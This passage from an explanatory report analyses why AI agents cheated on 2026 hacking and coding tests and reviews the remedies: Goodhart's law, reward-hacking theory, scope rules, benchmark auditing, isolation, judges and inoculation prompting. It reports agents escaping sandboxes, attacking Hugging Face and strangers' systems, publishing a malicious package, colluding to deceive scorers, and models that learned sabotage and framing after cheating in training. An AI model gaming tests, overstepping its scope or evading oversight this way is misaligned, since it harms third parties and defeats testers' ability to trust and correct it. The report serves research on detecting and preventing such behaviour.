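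The rates also depend on features of a test that have little to do with the model's general honesty. Roth and colleagues also tested four of their models on two coding benchmarks, and all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the modified Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the rate. On CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent when Phan and colleagues replaced its developer's software with a general-purpose program.

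Small tests are therefore more useful for comparing two prompts than for predicting how often an agent will cheat elsewhere. They are also much shorter than the runs that caused the most harm. Thaman stopped agents after 15 minutes and Kouremetis and colleagues after 30, while some of OpenAI's ExploitGym agents could run for several days.

A low cheating rate in a half-hour test is weak evidence about what an agent will do after two days on a task it cannot solve. Suppose an agent under the strict prompt had an 8.5 percent chance of cheating in every half-hour. The chance that it had cheated at least once after five hours would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. The real risk may not accumulate like this. On Terminal Bench, half of the agents that opened the planted files under the vague warning had done so by the end of the first quarter of the run, and an agent that has resisted a shortcut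 once may go on resisting it. But it may also give in later, as Qwen 3.6 Plus did when it read the write-up 80 messages after declining to. OpenAI's agents had instructions much like the strict prompt, with a written rule about method and a warning that other approaches would fail, and hundreds of them still broke the rule.

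## Why instructions do not capture every intended limit

Exact rules reduced cheating in most of the 2026 experiments, but testers can only write exact rules about shortcuts they have thought of. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists had studied this problem long before anyone tested an AI agent on a hacking benchmark. Much of their work concerns proxies, which are measurable substitutes for goals that are hard to measure. For example, a captured flag is a proxy for hacking skill.

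### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when someone tries to maximise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

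In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the highest scorers is picking partly for luck. If skill and luck each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and a model scores 20 points above average on a benchmark, the best guess is that its skill is only 10 points above average. Every inexact measure has this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as probably the easiest to correct with statistics.

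The extremal variant occurs when the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for. In a competition between people, a captured flag is fairly good evidence of a successful attack on the target. An agent that works for days and tries thousands of commands is more likely to get the flag some other way.

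In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything changes only the measure, and GenProg did much the same when it deleted the stored answers.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the language models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but that later models might be able to. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were organising joint projects to deceive a scorer.

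The damage from optimizing an imperfect measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not very rare. This may well be true of hacking benchmarks. The score reflects skill reasonably well in most runs, but a single discovery, such as the method for calculating ExploitGym flags, can make it a poor measure of skill on every task at once.

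### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. The robot keeps improving the attributes in its objective for as long as it can.

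For example, suppose that 100 units of a resource must be divided between two attributes, x and y, and that the true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. An even split is best, with a value of √50 + √50, or about 14.1. An optimiser whose objective mentions only x gives it all 100 units, for a value of √100 + √0 = 10. Giving everything to y would be equally bad, and every other way of dividing all 100 units would be better.

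An optimiser can use up y to get more x when y can be converted into x and the objective counts only x. This can happen even if the objective does not penalise y.

The objective may also look good for a long time. If x starts with 10 units and y with 90, the division is worth about 12.6. As the optimiser moves units to x, the true value rises to 14.1 at the even split, so someone who stopped checking there would have seen only improvement. The value then declines, but it falls below its starting point only when x has more than 90 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about a content recommendation website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but their objective covers only two of these. Whichever two they choose, users and owners together end up worse off than at the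 start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. In the 100-unit example that minimum is zero, which limits the loss. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss eventually exceeds any limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also show that a robot avoids the problem if it leaves all the missing attributes unchanged, but acknowledge that this is hard when the set of such attributes is large and unknown.

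The objective of a hacking test includes the flag but usually omits the privacy of an uninvolved company's customers. But the model only partly fits the 2026 incidents, because it assumes that the agent can always gain a little more of what the objective includes by giving up something it omits. An agent with an easy task gains nothing by attacking a third party, since the intended route is quicker. When the task is impossible by the intended route, even a slim chance elsewhere is an improvement. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the tasks its agents discussed on the message board were mostly ones no model had solved. Real agents also stop, refuse and run out of budget, which the model does not account for.

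### When a proxy is safe

The 100-unit objective leaves out half of what matters. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking for the first time so they could work out when a more careful simplification would be harmless.

A policy is a complete rule for how an agent acts in every situation. Its value under a reward function, written J, is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

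J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B).

The proxy and true reward functions are hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and a change that raises the agent's proxy score can never lower its true score.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless, because a policy that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the kitchen can at most make up that difference. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a policy that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer the second policy.

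Once the robot can act at random, even the harmless omission can result in a higher proxy score for worse behavior. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a proxy score and a true value of 0.6. One that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, any pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant reward gives the agent nothing to aim for, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly has not simplified anything that matters.

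Randomness matters because it lets an agent adjust its policy in small steps. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If the proxy weighs two things even slightly differently from the true reward, an agent that can freely shift its probabilities can get more of one and less of the other in amounts that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

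The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. A limit on method also depends on what the agent did earlier, since the same flag may come from an exploit or from a web search. The theory can cover such limits if the description of each situation includes the agent's history, but the number of situations then becomes enormous.

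The result is weaker when the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, such as all those without randomness. Some proxy is then unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding an unusual case in which all the policies differ along a single line. The guarantee is of limited use to a tester, because the proxy the tester has written may still be hackable, as the attic-only reward was. The full theorem still applies when the agent is limited to policies that already do well on the proxy, or to policies with only a little randomness.

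It is unclear which case describes an agent built on a language model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which suggests that the strict theorem applies. But the theorem requires that the agent can vary its behaviour freely, at least slightly, in each situation. A model has far fewer parameters than situations it could meet, so adjusting its behaviour in one situation affects its behaviour in many others. Skalse and colleagues have only a partial answer for infinite sets of policies restricted in this way.

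Their definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. A single disagreement makes a pair hackable, even if it is small and the agent is unlikely to encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a proxy with many small errors may not be hackable, but the 100-unit objective still can be. If ordinary divisions give x between 10 and 40 units, true value tends to rise with x in that range, but the optimiser's final division is worse than any of them.

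The theorem therefore gives testers reason not to expect a simplified scorer to withstand every possible strategy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further and calls reward hacking the inevitable result of optimising a compressed version of what people want. Skalse and colleagues write more cautiously that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they leave the question of how often agents hack to experiments.

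### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Employers have a similar problem with employees. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economic concept of a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would align the two parties perfectly, but people can hardly ever write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves some terms unstated. The buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither party intends to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

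Economists have several explanations for the gaps, and the hacking tests of 2026 provide examples of most of them. People may fail to foresee a circumstance, as when Irregular did not anticipate that a real company had nearly the same name as its invented one. They may not bother to write down a term that seems unnecessary, which is roughly why AISI did not tell its agents not to deceive people. Or they may leave out a term that nobody could enforce. CAISI's scorer for CVE-Bench could not detect which flaw an agent had used, so a rule about which flaw to use would have depended on the agent's cooperation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that it is a mistake to treat them all as poor engineering.

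Economists have studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some parts of the work. A school that pays teachers according to test scores gets more test preparation and less of everything else, so a fixed salary may be better even though the scores are easy to measure. Mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair have a reason to recommend repairs the customer does not need. In a hacking test, captured flags are easy to measure but restraint is not, so a stronger reward for flags can reduce restraint even if nobody has changed the rules.

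Human contracts work despite their gaps because the written words are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room and a vase stands in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because the contract has an implied term against breaking things. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

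Nobody could write these implied terms out in advance, because they depend on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for treating badly injured patients, breaking the vase may be fine, unless it is sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that giving an AI system a list of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Instead, they want the system to be able to predict which actions a community would judge to be wrong, and to count that judgement against an action when deciding what to do.

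The agents of 2026 could often recognize a rule but did not reliably follow it. For example, some agents given Kouremetis and colleagues' strict prompt mentioned the rule and then broke it.

The analogy is weaker for enforcement. A contractor who breaks an implied term can lose money and reputation, and she knows this while working. A tester cannot sue an agent or refuse to rehire it in any way that would matter to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such sanctions are hard to transfer to AI. They think guilt and shame have a more natural counterpart, since designers could build in a penalty for actions that the system expects people to condemn.

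### Instructions as evidence of intent

Another way to deal with incomplete instructions is to change how the agent reads them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She is thinking only of grass and dirt paths, so it does not occur to her to penalise lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes its reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

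Inverse reward design assumes that a robot's designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the settings she was thinking of. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour it produces in those settings and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could lie behind the written one. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour on maps without lava. If the designer was thinking only of such maps, her choice does not show which reward she meant, so the robot has to allow for both. In the experiments, it planned for the worst case among the plausible rewards.

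Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. Lava covered about 5 percent of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed their reward literally, even when they had no sensor built to recognise it. The method also helped in a version that imitated reward hacking, in which two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for some squares in the test. The literal robot relied on the sensor used in its reward, while the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target where both readings matched.

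People interpret each other in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

The same reasoning applies to a tester who tells an agent to obtain a flag, with a closed network in mind. If the sandbox works, an agent willing to attack anything will behave the same way as one willing to attack only the target, because both can reach only the target. The instruction is therefore no evidence that the tester would approve of attacks on anyone else. Suppose an agent has reached the internet and is considering attacking an outside company. The attack gains 1 point if the tester would allow anything and loses 100 points otherwise. On average, it is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99 percent sure that the tester would allow anything, and a brief instruction written for a closed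 network cannot justify that much confidence.

Inverse reward design has so far worked only in simple settings. The robot has to start with a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the experiments used rewards of a very simple form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. This is a serious drawback on a hacking test, because an agent that avoided everything its testers had not foreseen would rarely find a new way to break in.

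### Writing down the scope of a hacking test

Testers cannot forbid unexpected methods in general, because a good hacker finds routes that the defender overlooked, and testers want to measure this ability. For this reason, OpenAI counted the unforeseen shortcuts in o1-preview's capture-the-flag tasks as solutions.

Instructions for a hacking test cannot forbid most kinds of action. In Cybench's login task, the agent is supposed to find a username and password in the files and use them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also found credentials and used them. The commands might look almost the same, and the important difference is whose system they affect. The limit in a hacking test is therefore mostly about which systems the agent may act on rather than what kinds of action it may take.

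A list of forbidden actions is a poor way to describe scope because it covers only what somebody thought of, while an agent with a command line can try an effectively unlimited number of things. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a rule against reading a folder did not stop one model from running the files inside it. A list of permitted targets is much better, because a single sentence such as "attack only these two networks" excludes every other system, including those the tester has never heard of.

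Even a list of targets leaves gaps. Agents have to use some systems that they must not attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, had permission to download software from the package service but not to take control of it. It may also be unclear what counts as an attack. AISI named the networks its agents could attack, and an agent then wrote to strangers under false names to get them to accept malicious code. Some tests also have limits within the target. An ExploitGym agent that uses a neighbouring flaw instead of the intended one stays within the right program but spoils the measurement.

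Scoring can't easily make up for these gaps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls reward functions consequentialist if they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. Cybench's check for a matching string is such a reward. It can't penalise an attack on another company, because the outcome it checks doesn't include the state of that company's servers.

Testers can instead build the limit into the environment by cutting off whatever is out of scope. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment lacks a constraint that the designers left implicit. It adds that the boundary between the two is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs had both faults, since the scorer checked only the flag and the package service gave agents a way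 out of the environment.

Even a correct instruction about scope can fail if the agent is wrong about what environment it is in. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines this kind of error, based on Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking. An agent's model of the world is exploitable if one policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, it described the registry in its reasoning as simulated. The plan would have been good in a simulation, but the registry was real, so it was an attack on strangers. The paper proves that such reversals are practically unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. Restricting the agent to a finite set almost always guarantees that a safe proxy reward exists, but it does not guarantee a safe world model.

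### How human testers handle scope

Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The client is paying for attacks it has not foreseen, so it cannot list every permitted method. Instead, it normally signs an agreement about scope with the testers, often called the rules of engagement, which typically names the systems they may attack and the dates when they may attack them. The agreement may rule out a few methods, such as overloading a live server or deceiving staff. It usually also names someone to call if anything goes wrong or a tester is unsure whether a system belongs to the client.

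Such an agreement can be short because many limits apply without being written into it. It does not need to forbid breaking into an uninvolved company, since access without the owner's permission is a crime in many countries and the client cannot permit it. Similarly, OpenAI could not have authorised an attack on Hugging Face in the 2026 tests, however it had worded the prompt, because only Hugging Face could consent. Limits therefore do not come only from the tester's intentions, and an agent that knows nothing about those intentions can still know that a stranger's server is out of bounds.

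Like an agreement with a human tester, AISI's prompt listed networks to attack and systems to leave alone. Most runs stayed within scope, but copying such an agreement into a prompt does not reproduce the other conditions a human tester works under. A human tester knows whether she is on the real internet, while several of Anthropic's agents had only a false description of their environment. She can also call the client, whereas OpenAI's agents had no user to contact, and she risks her career if she goes out of scope.

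### Specification or motivation

All these theories explain how an agent can do harm because its instructions left something out. They do not explain the many agents in the 2026 incidents that stated the limit correctly in their reasoning and crossed it anyway. METR concludes that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because they thought it would help the joint effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A more complete instruction would not have given them any new information, so the fault seems to lie in their motivation.

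An experiment on coding tasks also suggests that two models can understand an evaluator's weakness equally well but differ in whether they exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could predict what an imperfect evaluator would accept, and whether they went on to exploit it. Visible reward hacking appeared only in models that also showed signs of modelling the evaluator. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen their ability to model the evaluator, but safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. The result comes from a single test environment and may not carry over to long cybersecurity tasks.

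Defenders of the specification view can reply that a model's motivations come largely from training, and that training rewards are themselves specifications. If a training task rewards any attempt that passes, and some attempts pass by improper means, the reward reinforces those means whatever the developer intended. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains the incident partly in this way. A model that had completed a training task in May with the help of the first message board became more likely to join another board later. On this account, the July prompt and the earlier training rewards were both specifications for OpenAI's agents. The prompt clearly stated the limit on method, but the rewards had not enforced limits of that kind.

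Experimental evidence suggests that training can make agents more likely to overstep intended limits. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that were open to cheating, it attacked outside systems in simulations more readily than the company's released models did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models gamed a set of simple tests without being trained on them, and concludes that the behaviour does not result from particular training choices. However, those models had already been through a great deal of other training, and the tests hid their safety objectives. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of missing instructions than about agents that know a limit and ignore it.

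If the reply counts every bad disposition as proof of a faulty reward, no observation could count against the theory. A disposition can also be bad even when every reward was correct. "Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which a robot that avoids lava and one that ignores it earn the same reward on maps without lava, so training on those maps cannot favour the better one. Likewise, a model that never had a chance to enter a stranger's system during training may have learned to respect other people's property, or only to attack whatever is within reach. Correcting the rewards for the existing tasks would not help, because those tasks never included the situations in which the two dispositions lead to different behaviour.

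A useful way to diagnose the behaviour is to ask which change would have altered it. When researchers re-ran Claude Opus 4.7 with a note from the operator forbidding access to the real company's website, in every run it stopped attacking the site. For that model, a missing or misleading instruction was a large part of the problem. Explicit rules also had a large effect on Cybench and Terminal Bench, which suggests that the same is true of much of the cheating on short tests. An agent that restates a rule and then breaks it has a different problem, and its developer has to look for the cause in its training. OpenAI's agents mostly have this second problem, but OpenAI has not published the comparison that would show whether their training rewarded the wrong behaviour or merely failed to cover situations like the one in July.

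## Repairs to tests, scoring and training

An agent will game a test only if it has an opportunity and is inclined to use it. Clearer instructions can only reduce the inclination, and many of OpenAI's agents broke a rule even though they could restate it. Testers and developers have therefore also changed the tests, the scoring and the training. Some of these changes remove opportunities, some make models less inclined to take them, and a few affect only whether people can detect gaming.

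### Auditing a test before agents take it

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to game a benchmark before any agent takes it. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, first studied reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes.

| Class | Fault in the test |
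|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can affect the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output can sway an AI judge |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words |
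| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks for something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on signals that the agent can influence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need, such as an open internet connection |

Several earlier cases fit these classes. GenProg could delete the stored answers because nothing isolated them from the programs under test. CAISI's scorer for CVE-Bench had a logic gap, and Kimi K3 could reach a published solution.

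The researchers turned the eight classes of fault into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for test makers, and BenchJack automates the checking. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark produces its scores, search for faults in each class, and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving anything. The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

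BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks of coding, web browsing and computer use. Its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so one general flaw could matter more than dozens of specific ones.

A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of tasks it could game fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers repeated the audit and patching on those four for up to three rounds. The share fell from near 100 percent to under 10 percent on all of them, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop computing. Patches did little for benchmarks that run the agent and the scorer in the same process, because fixing them requires changing the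 whole design.

This is good evidence that auditing removes opportunities for gaming from tests that are already fairly well designed. However, the researchers chose the four benchmarks because the first patch had worked on them, and none of the ten is a hacking benchmark. A result of zero means only that one auditor found nothing more. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by setting a budget. For example, testers might treat an environment as secure if an agent fails to break it after spending $10,000 trying. Such a budget would have to allow for cooperation between agents, as on OpenAI's message board.

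### Isolation

OpenAI and Anthropic have also removed opportunities for gaming by isolating their agents more strictly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two independent layers of network isolation for risky code, so that a single failure should not let an agent escape. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, such as the package service.

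Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That is probably true, because those agents simply used an open connection. OpenAI's agents got out without a direct connection, so how well the isolation works also matters.

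### Sharing solutions and transcripts

CAISI recommends that test makers distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format, because its AI reviewers made fewer false accusations of cheating when they knew the intended solution. But published solutions can also help agents cheat, and Kimi K3 downloaded one. CAISI therefore suggests sharing solutions only on request or making them harder to copy automatically.

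It also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts. After people discovered that agents could find later fixes in the stored history of SWE-bench's code, outsiders used public transcripts to work out how far this had affected the leaderboard. But a transcript of a successful attempt contains a working solution, which later agents could copy if it is published. Evaluators can limit this risk by publishing transcripts for only a representative sample of tasks.

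Abdelnabi and colleagues propose planting random marker values in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one, the testers know they cannot trust its score. Like shared transcripts, the markers reveal cheating but do not prevent it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also want test makers to replace old tasks regularly. This removes an opportunity to cheat, because a new task has no published walkthrough and is not in a model's training data.

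### Removing impossible tasks

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle before they run it. This check removes a reason for agents to look for shortcuts but leaves the shortcuts in place. It should help, since nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had solved. It would not end cheating, because agents on Cybench also cheated on tasks they could solve honestly.

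Checking solvability is difficult on ExploitGym because it lacks a complete set of working exploits. OpenAI could drop the 198 tasks that no model had solved, but this would also remove any that are difficult but solvable. Only tasks that at least one model had already solved would remain, so the benchmark could not show that a new model can do something no earlier model could, which is a large part of what a developer wants to know before a release.

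A task can also become impossible during the test, as in two of Anthropic's incidents. Checking the tasks beforehand would not have prevented this, so agents also need an acceptable way to stop.

Impossible tasks are still useful for measuring a model's inclination to cheat. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the stated scope. The company had never before tested a hacking exercise that both lacked such a solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

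### Scoring the method as well as the flag

A scorer that checks only the flag takes little compute and compares strings without error, but it accepts copied flags. A judge that also checks the method, like ExploitGym's, can reject them.

This costs more, because a second AI agent has to review every attempt. The judge can also be wrong. The better of ExploitGym's two judges agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts compared, but a judge that errs 5 percent of the time would still get 58 in a row right about once in twenty tries (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05). On the 210 flags that GPT-5.5 captured, the same error rate would produce about ten wrong verdicts.

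CAISI advises evaluators to match their effort to how often agents break the rules. If violations are rare, evaluators can search the transcripts afterwards and discard the attempts that contain them. If violations are common, they can build a judge into the scoring so that any violation automatically counts as a failure.

Either method makes the score more accurate, but agents can still take the shortcut. Whether it also discourages them from doing so depends on what they believe about it. OpenAI's agents wrongly expected a judge, so many of them looked for ways around it, and Redwood Research traces the attack on Hugging Face to these efforts. A real judge would probably have led to much the same behaviour, because the agents already acted as though one existed, but the incident does not show how well it would have worked.

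A judge may not be enough to stop an agent from submitting a copied flag. Suppose the agent has an impossible task and is trying only to maximise its score, with 1 point for a pass. If the scorer checks only the flag, a copied flag earns 1 point. With a judge, it earns the point only if the agent manages to disguise the copying, which happens with probability p. Stopping honestly earns nothing in either case, so the disguise is the better choice whenever p is above zero. If correctly reporting that the task was impossible earned c points, the disguise would be worthwhile only when p was greater than c.

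### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was expanding the use of training graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Unlike a judge in a one-off test, a grader in training affects what the model learns, so it could make future agents less inclined to cheat.

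A reward for reporting broken tasks has to depend on the report being correct. If solving a task earned 1 point and any claim that it was broken earned 0.2, an agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task would do better to call it broken. Anthropic had a similar worry about making Mythos 5 lazy. To reward only correct reports, a developer has to know which tasks are broken, and one way to know is to break some of them on purpose.

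OpenAI has not published results for this training. The best evidence that a safe exit helps comes from experiments that offered one to already trained models, such as Gomez's reporting tool and the re-runs in which Anthropic's internal research model could end a failed task without penalty. These experiments show that offering an exit can change what an agent does, but not that a model trained this way would stop without being offered one.

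OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions even after finding exposed credentials. It concedes that these limits are hard to draw in training, because users often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

### Repairing the training tasks

Anthropic has tried to keep models from being rewarded for cheating. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before these behaviors appeared and changed the tasks that had encouraged them.

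In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after repair. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

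These repairs remove opportunities for gaming during training so that the model does not become inclined to look for them later. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to find out what might happen without such repairs. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations, the original model never carried out an unauthorised attack, but the trained model attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it did so even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons.

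The comparison with the starting version makes the training a plausible cause, but it does not fully separate the effect of cheating from the effect of further reinforcement learning, which might also have made the model more persistent. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests with no clear scorer, so an ordinary test of its conduct could have missed the problem.

### How cheating in training can spread

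An Anthropic study published in November 2025 had already linked cheating in training to wider misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that the training had not rewarded. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list, which includes sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

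*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the study: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and changing the instructions it received during training. Standard safety training only partly worked. The Decoder reports that it made the model behave well in conversation but not on programming tasks.

Researchers changed the instructions to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell sharply. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating, that misbehaviour increased. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a model for behaviour it treats as forbidden reinforces rule-breaking in general, while giving it permission limits what it learns to the cheating itself.

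This fits with the experiments in which bans reduced cheating. Those bans applied to models that had already been trained, which earned no reward for breaking them. In the Anthropic study, the model could earn a reward during training by cheating despite the ban, so the training reinforced disobedience as well as cheating.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, in a simpler form of training in which a model imitates examples. They changed the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour explicitly, for instance by asking for code written only to pass the tests. In four settings, the models then learned less of that behaviour and kept most of the useful skills from the same examples. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in Claude's real training as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

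### Does reframing remove the inclination?

Outside researchers have partly confirmed the result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it had to cheat to pass. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they scored higher on measures of misconduct such as blackmail and framing a colleague. With inoculation prompts, the models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes did not become more misaligned, which suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

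They also tried to teach the same message before the training, by having the model read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. What a model says about cheating therefore does not reliably predict how further training will affect it.

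Other replications gave less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. But their models showed little wider misbehaviour to begin with, and the margins of error were large, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Cheating in training can evidently lead to wider misbehaviour, but it does not always do so.

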